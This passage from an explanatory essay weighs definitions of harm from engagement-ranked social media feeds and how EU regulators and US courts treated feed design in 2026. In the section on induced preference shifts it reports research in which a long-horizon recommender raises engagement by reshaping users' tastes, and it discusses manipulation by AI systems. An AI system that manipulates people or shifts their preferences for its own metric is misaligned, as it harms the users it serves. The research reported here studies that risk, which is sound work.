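U is the user's well-being. P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to outcome y′ for this user, given what actually happened, and Σ sums over every possible y′. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the user would have been better off under the default. A matching formula for benefit keeps the cases in which the user would have been worse off under the default, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average well-being between the two actions.

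This definition can identify harm that doesn't show up in averages. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die of the disease. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but only the second treatment kills anyone. Half of the people it kills, a tenth of all patients, would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1.

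Something similar could be true of feeds. Suppose that with either feed, half of users are at 5.5 on a ten-point scale of well-being and half are at 6.5, but everyone at 5.5 with one feed would be at 6.5 with the other. Ranking lowers the well-being of half of users by a full point, so its expected harm is 0.5. A randomised experiment would find identical results in both groups, because nobody can use both feeds at once. A null result on average well-being shows that harm and benefit roughly cancel out, though both could be large.

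The main objection is that the answer depends on the default. Suppose someone's well-being is 6.0 with the current feed.

| Alternative | Well-being under it | Harm done by the current feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| No feed at all | 5.8 | None (a benefit of 0.2) |
| Best available feed | 6.5 | 0.5 |

All of these answers are correct. A parent deciding whether a child should have an account needs to compare the feed with no feed, while a platform choosing its default setting needs to compare it with a chronological feed. Comparing it with the best available feed is a harsh standard, since any company whose product could be improved would count as harming all its customers.

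Richens and colleagues think that whether something was harmful, like whether a treatment was effective, can't be answered without specifying a comparison. In their examples, a doctor who neglects to give the standard treatment harms the patient, whereas a passing stranger who doesn't give it only fails to help. By that reasoning, the best available feed is a fair baseline only if a platform owes its users the best feed it could build, and the formula can't determine whether it does.

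*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if they end up below that level and choosing the action over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. Customers who leave no tip harm an American waiter, who normally gets one, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects tips. If users can reasonably expect a well-being of 6.1, the current feed harms them, because it leaves them below that level and a chronological feed would have given them 6.2. If they can expect only 5.9, the current feed doesn't harm them, however good the alternatives are.

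Beckers and colleagues also use a different test of causation. In an example they discuss, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so by the simple counterfactual test the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so by their test the heart attack harmed him.

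A feed can pre-empt other influences in the same way. A woman's feed might teach her to hate her neighbours' party when, without it, she would have watched partisan television and come to hate the party just as much. On the counterfactual definition the feed did not harm her, but on the causal definition it did (if she is now below the default level), because she didn't watch television. If television would have been even worse for her, Beckers and colleagues would still call the feed's effect harm, but not "strict" harm, and the platform could argue that the feed was the lesser evil.

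Each side offers cases that it says the other's definition gets wrong. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier, but if the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot him instead. If we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, so the causal definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. Beckers and colleagues reply with a doctor whose routine prescription causes a terrible allergic reaction. If routine practice is the default action, Richens and colleagues' definition implies that the doctor did no harm. By the same logic, if the industry's usual ranking were the default, no platform would harm anyone by using it, though Richens and colleagues would say that this is a reason to choose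 another default.

The causal definition seems better for assigning blame, since a platform shouldn't escape responsibility just because a television channel would otherwise have done the same damage. Anyone deciding whether to change a feed needs the counterfactual definition, because the change won't help if television would do the same damage instead.

### What people would not choose on reflection

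Both of those definitions require somebody to measure well-being. A preference-based definition leaves the judgement to users, so a feed harms them when it gives them what they would not choose on reflection. This respects people's own ideas of a good life, and it explains why someone can use an app for hours and wish they hadn't.

People's behaviour is a poor guide to what they would choose on reflection. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines someone who stops scrolling at a video for twelve seconds. They may love such videos, think them a waste of time, or hate this one and want no more like it. They may not have been watching, because their spouse was talking. A program that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases. Brown also cites an experiment in which 78% of participants set limits on their own phone use that they couldn't easily override, though nobody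 paid them to. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. When a guest empties a bowl of crisps, the host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host would probably have been right to conclude that the guest loved salad.

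Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a chance q that it still wants more. The impulsive self reacts only to the post in front of it. With probability p the post hooks it, and the user moves on to the next one whatever the reflective self wants. Each post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. On these assumptions:

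**net benefit of a visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)**

The first part covers the posts the reflective self wanted, and the second covers those the user saw after the reflective self wanted no more. In this example, v = 2 and W = 1.

| | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed (p = 0.5, q = 0.9) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More satisfying feed (q = 0.944) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
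| More gripping feed (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Even more gripping feed (p = 0.95) | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

The satisfying feed and the gripping feed produce visits of the same length, so a platform that measures only time can't tell which one it has built. Engagement climbs as p rises, then collapses at p = 0.95, where users who understand their own weakness stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy but misreads their behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on greed.

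They also assume that what people prefer on reflection is what they really want, which is the weak point of the definition. A tired teacher who says she ought to watch lectures may be repeating somebody else's idea of a good evening, and the silly videos may do her more good. People can also approve, on reflection, of a feed that makes them treat others worse. For example, when Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on users' own answers, most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the users' political opponents.

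The feed may also have helped to shape the preferences people use when they reflect. Brown recounts how the BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian and bisexual characters. Brown counts this as a real benefit, but also invents a case in which recommendations mislead someone. Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees a lot of conservative religious content only because of the part of London where she lives. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and withdraws from her family to correct this.

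### Setbacks to interests

The philosopher Joel Feinberg wanted a definition of harm for deciding when a state may use force. Under his definition, which Cohen (2018) quotes in *Harm*, only "setbacks of interest that are wrongs, and wrongs that are setbacks to interest" count as harms. A person has an interest in whatever they have a stake in, such as their property or bodily safety.

Because harm requires a wrong, many ordinary misfortunes don't count as harm. A tennis player who loses a championship and a shopkeeper whose rival sells something better both suffer setbacks, but nobody has wronged them. Feinberg gives the example of a person so frail that a sneeze could knock them over, who still can't demand that other people stop sneezing. Similarly, a columnist who loses readers when a platform changes its ranking weights hasn't been harmed unless the platform owed her that audience. Cohen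 argues that open and honest discussion on a campus may hurt people but never harms them, because taking part wrongs no one. If that extends to social media, an upsetting political argument in someone's feed isn't a harm either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* sets out the objection that this definition of harm may depend entirely on the idea of a wrong. If we have to know whether a feed wrongs its users before we can say that it harms them, the definition returns us to the original dispute. The baseline problem also returns. Cohen asks whether someone in a boat who turns away from a drowning woman sets back her interests or merely fails to advance them. The answer depends on where we think her interests stood before the boat arrived.

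### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

One possible harm is interference with people's autonomy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a program trained to maximise engagement over a long period can either find what users like or change what they like to something easier to supply. If people obsessed with one subject click more reliably than people with broad tastes, the program can increase engagement by making users obsessive.

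They tested this on simulated users whose tastes could drift and who became more predictable when they had certain tastes. One program aimed only for the next click, a second planned ahead, and a third planned ahead but was penalised for changing users' tastes. The researchers then scored the items each program chose against three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
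|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user developed with this program | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term program looks best when judged by the tastes it produced in users, but what it served them had slightly negative value by their original tastes.

The simulation shows that the incentive is coherent, but not that real platforms act on it. The researchers deliberately built an environment that would reward changing users' tastes, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice. X's published formula adds up predicted reactions to a single post, so it is closer to the short-sighted program, which also changed users' tastes, but by less. Real people may also resist such changes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*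 (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing tastes.

A deeper difficulty is that people welcome many changes in their tastes. Someone who learns to love opera from a feed would also score those recordings poorly by their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that a program shouldn't try to keep people as they are, so they added the comparison with random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. But people don't develop their tastes by looking at random posts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of judging a system that can alter the preferences people use to judge it. Each one either tends to allow influence that people may not want or is too cautious.

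### Manipulation and ordinary influence

Friends, teachers and novelists change what people want, and we don't usually call that harm. The complaint about feeds has to be that they change what people want in an objectionable way, such as by manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups their answers by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

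One influential account, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Feeds fit this definition quite well, since hardly any users know how much weight the ranking gives to a reply. But a teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing, and most people would call a guilt trip manipulative even when the victim recognises it.

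Michael Klenk's account fits engagement ranking better. On his view, people manipulate someone when they influence that person without caring whether their method reveals any reasons to them. A formula that rewards replies treats a good argument and an insult alike if both get replies. The account can apply even if the engineers who chose the formula didn't intend to anger anyone and the program has no intentions at all. It may be too broad, though, because it could also count dressing up for a first date as manipulation.

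*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) divides manipulation into four parts: whether a system gains from changing people, whether it reliably acts on that incentive, whether people are unaware of it, and whether it harms them. The fourth can't help define harm, because it would make the argument that feeds harm people by manipulating them circular. It also seems possible to wrong people by manipulating them for their own good. A feed that secretly made its users kinder might wrong them even if all of them were better off.

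Defenders of ranking often answer that some influence is unavoidable because every feed has some order, but this doesn't justify every kind of influence. The encyclopedia's article makes a good comparison with a crowded underground train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to push a rival candidate out of the door.

### Damage to public life

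A feed could also damage elections, trust or public debate while every user remains content with it. Suppose that ranking makes a feed more enjoyable, which raises each user's wellbeing by 0.1 points, but that when the whole country uses it, politics becomes hostile enough to lower everyone's wellbeing by 0.3. Someone at 6.0 who switches to a chronological feed alone drops to 5.9, because the country stays as hostile as before. If everyone switched, everyone would be at 6.2. Each user therefore has reason to keep the ranked feed, even though its widespread use leaves everyone 0.2 points worse off.

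This example is the best case for a collective definition of harm, and it shows why consent and consumer choice can't settle the matter. But the counterfactual definition already covers it, if the alternative is one in which everybody's feed changes at once.

Some people also claim that a society itself can suffer harm. The British judge Patrick Devlin argued in the 1960s that a society may use the law to defend its shared morality, because it would disintegrate without that morality. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart accepted that a society needs some shared rules, such as limits on violence, but denied that every change in its morality destroys it. A society's survival is also not always good. *The Limits of Law* points out that apartheid South Africa disintegrated and that nobody has a duty to restore it. A critic who says that feeds damage "society" therefore has to name the institution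 at risk and explain what it does for people.

Critics name polarisation more often than any other harm, but it isn't clearly harmful in itself. When one party wants to keep slavery and another wants to abolish it, the distance between them isn't the problem, and meeting halfway would be no improvement. Campaigns for justice often divide a country before they succeed. It can also be reasonable to dislike a party, for instance one that wants to take away your vote. Polarisation does cause some harm regardless of who is right, such as when relatives stop speaking or voters reject a sensible law because of who proposed it. How harmful it is therefore depends on what it leads to in each case.

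The gravest consequence of affective polarisation would be political violence, but that link is disputed. People who hate their opponents may find it easier to excuse an attack on them, but tens of millions of Americans dislike the other party intensely and almost none of them attack anyone. When Stray and colleagues' rankers reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, support for political violence did not measurably change. This is only weak evidence against a link, because even if support for violence had fallen by the same amount, the change would have been very hard to detect.

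### How a tiny average could matter

If hostility does become dangerous beyond some point, a tiny average shift can matter in a large population. Suppose a feed raises hostility by 0.027 SD, the size of Stray's effect in the opposite direction, and that the danger begins two SDs above the original average. On a bell curve, 2.275% of people are past that threshold before the shift. Afterwards the threshold is only 1.973 SDs above the new average, and 2.425% are past it:

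**100 million × (0.02425 − 0.02275) = 150,000 more people**

That is an increase of nearly 7% in the dangerous group.

The calculation assumes that hostility is normally distributed even far from the average, which survey measures can't be because their scales have limits. The average gap between Americans' ratings of the two parties was 56 degrees in 2020, and if its SD were 25 degrees, the threshold would be a gap of 106 on a scale that stops at 100. The calculation also assumes that feeds move everybody by the same amount. If only moderates respond to feeds, nobody crosses the line, and if the most hostile people respond most, far more than 150,000 do. The confidence interval around the estimate of 0.027 implies anything from almost nobody to roughly 280,000 people. Finally, the 150,000 are people with hostile feelings, and how many of them would ever act on those feelings is unknown.

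### Demoting angry political posts

The definitions lead to different conclusions when we apply them to a specific proposal. Suppose a platform moves angry political posts down everyone's feed. Some of these posts are insults, and one is the nurse's post that blames the governor for a patient's death after the local hospital closed.

If the present feed is the default, the average reader probably gains a little from re-ranking under the counterfactual definition. Piccardi's participants felt less angry and sad while scrolling, though Stray's rankers did not measurably change well-being. The nurse loses part of her audience, and some readers would lose too, such as a patient who never hears that the hospital has closed. The published averages don't show how many readers would lose.

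Not all readers would choose the demotion on reflection. Many users say they don't want the political posts that ranking selects, but some would miss angry posts from their own side. Letting users turn the demotion off would serve both groups.

On Feinberg's definition, the nurse has suffered a setback but no harm, unless the platform owed her equal treatment and demoted her because of her politics. Her readers have a stronger complaint, because a platform that secretly reranked their feeds would be using hidden influence, even if its aim was to make them friendlier. Most of Piccardi's participants noticed no difference, but they had agreed to take part. Klenk's test is harder to pass, even with full disclosure. The nurse's post gives people a reason to be angry, and a formula that penalises all anger ignores that reason, just as a formula that rewards replies would.

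Whether the change is good for public life depends on whether it mostly removes pointless abuse or grievances. If it mostly removes grievances, fewer people will hear about the hospital, and the country may be calmer but worse governed.

A platform would do reasonably well on every definition if it demoted only posts like those Piccardi targeted, told its users it was doing so, and let them switch the demotion off. Demoting angry posts in general would do worse, because it would also demote the nurse's post.

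## How regulators and courts define the harm

Regulators and judges have to decide what counts as an injury and how closely a feed must be connected to it, though they seldom debate definitions of harm. Under European law, the question is whether a platform has controlled a risk to the public, so nobody has to come forward as a victim. In the United States, the most closely watched case of 2026 was about whether two companies had injured one woman.

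### The EU's systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess each year the "systemic risks" that their services create. The article groups the risks under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content
- damage to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression
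- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects concerning gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental well-being

Platforms must consider how their recommender systems (the law's term for programs that rank or suggest content) influence each of these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. If they fail, the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

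Article 38 gives users a right that applies whether or not a recommender system poses a risk. For each one, a very large platform must offer at least one option that is not based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts would normally qualify. The platform may keep the personalised feed as the default, which leaves users to switch themselves.

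A platform can breach Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act without any proof that it has harmed a particular person. The European Commission has to show that the platform assessed a risk badly or did too little to reduce it.

### Three preliminary findings

The Commission issued three findings of this kind about feeds in 2026.

| | TikTok, 6 February | Facebook and Instagram, 10 July | TikTok, 6 November |
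|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations | The same four features | Repeated recommendation of similar videos on the For You page |
| Alleged injury | Compulsive use and weaker self-control | Unhealthy habits and compulsive use | Damage to mental health from long runs of videos about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image |
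| Alleged failure of assessment | Disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it | Disregarded minors' night-time use and how optimising reels and stories could encourage excessive use | Identified some of the risks but did not analyse them properly |
| Change the Commission wants | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender less engagement-oriented | Rely on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time |

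The European Commission explains its first finding in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), saying that a constant supply of new videos puts the brain into "autopilot mode". TikTok already had screen-time tools, but the Commission thought they were too easy to dismiss. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

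The European Commission's July finding, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), makes nearly the same case against Meta and adds that parental controls work only for parents with the time and technical skill to use them. Meta was then to inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing.

The November finding is the most important one for engagement-optimised ranking because it concerns which videos TikTok recommends, whereas scrolling and autoplay affect how long people watch. EU officials told reporters that, as far as they knew, no regulator had taken such action against a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and deliberately focused on videos that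 broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. A single "what I eat in a day" video may be harmless, but the officials argued that hundreds in a row can harm a vulnerable viewer.

TikTok has tools for breaking up such sequences, but the Commission considers them ineffective. It says that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distort how the platform works (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). The company says it gives users "direct and intuitive control".

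Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Pecher and colleagues' bots received a long run of political videos, but recipe videos replaced most of their vaccine and climate videos, so the strength of a rabbit hole evidently varies by subject. Their audit did not test videos about sadness or body image.

All three findings are preliminary, and the Commission may still revise them. It opened the Meta case in May 2024 and took more than two years to reach this stage. In September 2026 it proposed a KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision.

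### Checking a platform's own homework

The DSA relies heavily on platforms to describe their own risks. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how TikTok did this in its 2025 report. TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" could harm people even if each video was within the rules. But it rated this risk as part of a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers issues such as social comparison and extended use. It rated the category as a whole medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

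Readers can't tell from those ratings how dangerous TikTok thinks its recommendations are. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos that are individually acceptable. As Isola points out, the removal figures don't show whether someone still gets a fifth acceptable video on the same theme. The report also doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates.

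The law also requires an independent audit every year, which the platform pays for. Isola criticises only TikTok's assessment, but the same criticism applies to the audits. An auditor can confirm that TikTok has a dispersion system and that its removal figures are accurate without learning whether the feed has become safer. Dittmer argues that the DSA leaves regulators to prove a breach without setting clear enough standards, and wants binding design rules that companies must show they have met. Auditors could check a rule such as "no more than three videos on dieting in any twenty" by counting, but somebody would have to choose the number and decide what a dieting video is.

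### The Los Angeles verdict

American courts had no equivalent of Article 34, so lawyers turned to the ordinary law of negligence. A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would, and it has to pay compensation if that failure injures someone. In a related claim, called *failure to warn*, lawyers argue that the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users.

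K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, told a Los Angeles jury that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube liable for both. It awarded her $3 million to compensate for injuries including anxiety, depression and self-harm, and another $3 million to punish the companies. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, Meta's share is 70% ($4.2 million) and Google's is 30% ($1.8 million). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

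The main obstacle to K.G.M.'s case was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. She could not sue over the posts she saw, so her lawyers blamed the platforms' design, particularly Instagram's infinite scroll and YouTube's autoplay. Meta objected that infinite scroll had only led her to other people's content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this argument in a pretrial ruling for the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025). She held that a feature can be harmful in itself even if its effect is to keep someone looking at harmful posts. There was evidence that infinite scroll had harmed K.G.M., so a jury had to decide whether it had.

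Critics describe this as treating Instagram like a defective product. In California, a design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. K.G.M.'s claims went to trial as negligence, so she had to prove carelessness as well as a dangerous design.

The K.G.M. verdict does not cover ranking. Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, quotes an instruction that the Los Angeles jury could not hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to the plaintiff. If a girl watched 200 dieting videos because each one started automatically after the last, then on the theory the jury heard, the company could be liable for the autoplay but not for the program that chose dieting videos over cooking videos.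 The Commission's November finding, by contrast, targets the recommendation of content.

The effects of the features and the content are hard to separate in practice. Autoplay keeps people watching only if the next video interests them, and the ranking program is designed to pick one that does. Kuhl's answer, when she refused to set the verdict aside in June, was that the features could cause addiction "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". That is plausible if almost any appealing content would have kept K.G.M. scrolling, but less so if only a well-chosen sequence could have.

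Both companies filed notices of appeal in July (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*). The main issues are likely to be Section 230 and free speech, and a reversal would affect thousands of similar lawsuits.

### What "substantial factor" means

The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) asked the jury whether Meta's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm". California's standard instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. The jury did not have to find that Instagram was the only or even the main cause of K.G.M.'s problems.

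Conduct normally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The law is therefore close to the counterfactual definition of harm, except when two causes were each enough on their own. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither person who started one can escape liability by arguing that the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway.

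PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that Meta argued K.G.M. had struggled for other reasons, especially a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. This argument would defeat her claim only if her home life would have left her just as ill without Instagram. A home life that made her more vulnerable to Instagram would not be a defence, because negligence law generally makes careless defendants responsible for injuries to unusually fragile people too.

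A plaintiff in such a case has to show that the feature can cause this type of injury, which lawyers call general causation, and K.G.M. relied partly on an expert witness for that. She also has to show that the feature caused her own injury, and the evidence for this included K.G.M.'s testimony that autoplay had contributed to her addiction. On the claim about warnings, her mother testified that if she had known of the dangers earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone".

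A jury's verdict is good evidence about the family in the case but weak evidence about social media in general, because a feed can injure one person even if the average effect on teenagers is zero.

The companies may have better evidence. In August 2026, US senators questioned TikTok about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin, citing Bloomberg, writes that an internal TikTok review found Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users who didn't receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. His death alone can't show whether the changes would have helped him, but comparing the whole control group with other users could show whether they worked. Courts can order companies to hand over such comparisons.

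### New Mexico and the settlements

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The two verdicts rest on different laws. New Mexico sued under its consumer-protection statute, and the jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children, including from sexual predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The sum is a penalty rather than compensation, based on 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. The state did not have to prove that a particular feature had made a particular child ill.

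A second phase of the case, which a judge decided without a jury, came closer to a collective definition of harm. The state argued that Meta had created a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with something that belongs to the public, such as its health or safety. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that New Mexico had a teenage mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. The court ordered Meta to establish a $567 million fund, of which $420 million will pay for treatment. Meta told Source NM that it would appeal.

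Later that month, Meta settled with most of the other states during a trial in California. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the company admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to restrict teenagers' late-night access and daily time on its apps. About $5 billion of this depends on the states persuading Meta's competitors to accept similar commitments. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, and Florida was still litigating in November. TikTok settled with Alabama in September. EU officials said that agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their case does.

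If a case settles, no court has to decide whether a limit on teenagers' time on social media prevents an injury, or whether the state could have imposed that limit by law.

### The free-speech objection

Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, thinks private settlements appeal to governments partly because they can get results that would be unconstitutional if a law required them. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars many of the laws and legal claims that states have tried against platforms. Users whose feeds change under a settlement have no real chance to challenge it.

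Opponents of the K.G.M. verdict make a broader objection. The columnist David French, whom Calvert quotes, argues that a social media site, unlike a cigarette, delivers speech. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar, adds that television series and novels also use cliffhangers to keep people watching and reading. It is not obvious why a jury that can punish autoplay couldn't also punish a novelist for using cliffhangers.

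Kuhl's position is roughly that an infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts say, so a court can restrict it without judging anyone's message. That reasoning doesn't extend to ranking, which determines which messages people see first. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts according to its own content standards as protected expression, comparable to a newspaper's choice of articles. The Court said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave. Whether pure engagement ranking is protected is therefore unsettled, and a platform that ranks posts using both predicted replies and its own rules on abuse would have a claim to be exercising editorial judgement.

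A law requiring platforms to demote hostile political posts, as Piccardi's extension did, would regulate speech based on its content, and an American court would probably strike it down. Legislators could instead bar platforms from counting replies when they rank posts, a rule that would apply regardless of a post's content. This would still change which opinions spread, and legislators might choose it for that reason, but they would not have to define hostility.

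European law also gives weight to free expression, and EU officials stress that their TikTok case does not require the removal of any video. This only partly answers the fear of censorship, since a video that no feed recommends may find few viewers. The legal basis for the Commission's approach is also disputed. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the legality of the preliminary findings against Meta.

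### Australia's choice of default

Australia's My Feed, My Way plan does not require a finding of harm. Parliament passed it in November 2026, but platforms' duties under it have not yet begun.

The law goes further than the DSA mainly because platforms will have to present every user with the choice about personalised recommendations, whereas a European user may never find the setting. It will not move anyone to a chronological feed automatically.

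A rule like this is easier to defend against the free-speech objection because users decide what they see. But it would probably do little to reduce polarisation. People who enjoy a hostile feed can keep it, and switching to a chronological feed has had little effect on polarisation within a few months.

### Why nobody has won a case about polarisation

None of these findings, verdicts or settlements treats polarisation as an injury. Even American lawsuits over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained millions of Facebook users' data for political campaigns, have mostly concerned privacy. Keller notes that most of the states in the Meta settlement also settled claims over Cambridge Analytica, for a total of $459 million.

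The design argument that worked in Los Angeles would probably fail for a claim about polarisation. K.G.M. could claim that infinite scroll hurt her whatever the posts were about. Somebody who says a feed made them hate Republicans is complaining about posts that attack Republicans and the program that recommended them, and Section 230 generally protects platforms from such claims. Political speech also has the strongest constitutional protection. Negligence law compensates people for harms such as illness, injury and lost property. Disliking a political party is not a harm of this kind, and few people who dislike one would say they had been injured.

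Causation would be harder to prove too. A plaintiff who relies on statistics about the population has to show that the feed probably made the difference in their own case. If feeds only ever push people in one direction, the chance that it did is:

**chance = (rate with the feed − rate without it) ÷ rate with the feed**

In the earlier example, a shift of 0.027 SD raises the share of dangerously hostile people from 2.275% to 2.425%. The chance that the feed made the difference for any one of them is 0.15 ÷ 2.425, or about 6%. American civil courts require a probability above 50%, so the feed would have to more than double the rate, to above 4.55%. On a bell curve, that takes a shift of about 0.31 SD, more than eleven times the shift in the example. A feed could therefore harm 150,000 people without any of them being able to win in court.

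Personal evidence can make up for weak statistics, as K.G.M.'s did, but it is less convincing about politics. A teenager can remember being unable to stop scrolling, but an adult whose opinion of the other party has worsened over ten years, while also watching television and arguing with relatives, can hardly know how much of that change came from a feed.

A public nuisance claim avoids the problem of the individual plaintiff, but a state would still have to show that the feed contributed significantly to the condition. Biedscheid could order Meta to pay for treatment, but there is no equivalent treatment for a polarised electorate. A court might order changes to the ranking instead, but that would raise the free-speech objection again.

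The DSA is better suited to the task, since Article 34 covers civic discourse and the Commission has to prove only a failure to assess or reduce a risk. But Article 34 doesn't mention polarisation, and officials would need to decide what counts as damage to civic discourse. They could not treat less political argument as an improvement in itself, because one of the Commission's concerns when it opened a case against Meta in April 2024 was that Facebook and Instagram were demoting political content.

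A failure to assess risk properly would be the easiest breach to prove. Suppose a platform's tests show that giving replies more weight increases hostile political posts by a third, and the platform adopts the change but omits the test from its risk report. The Commission can demand internal documents, as it did from TikTok. It could then argue that the platform ignored a foreseeable risk to civic discourse, without having to prove that any voter's feelings had changed.
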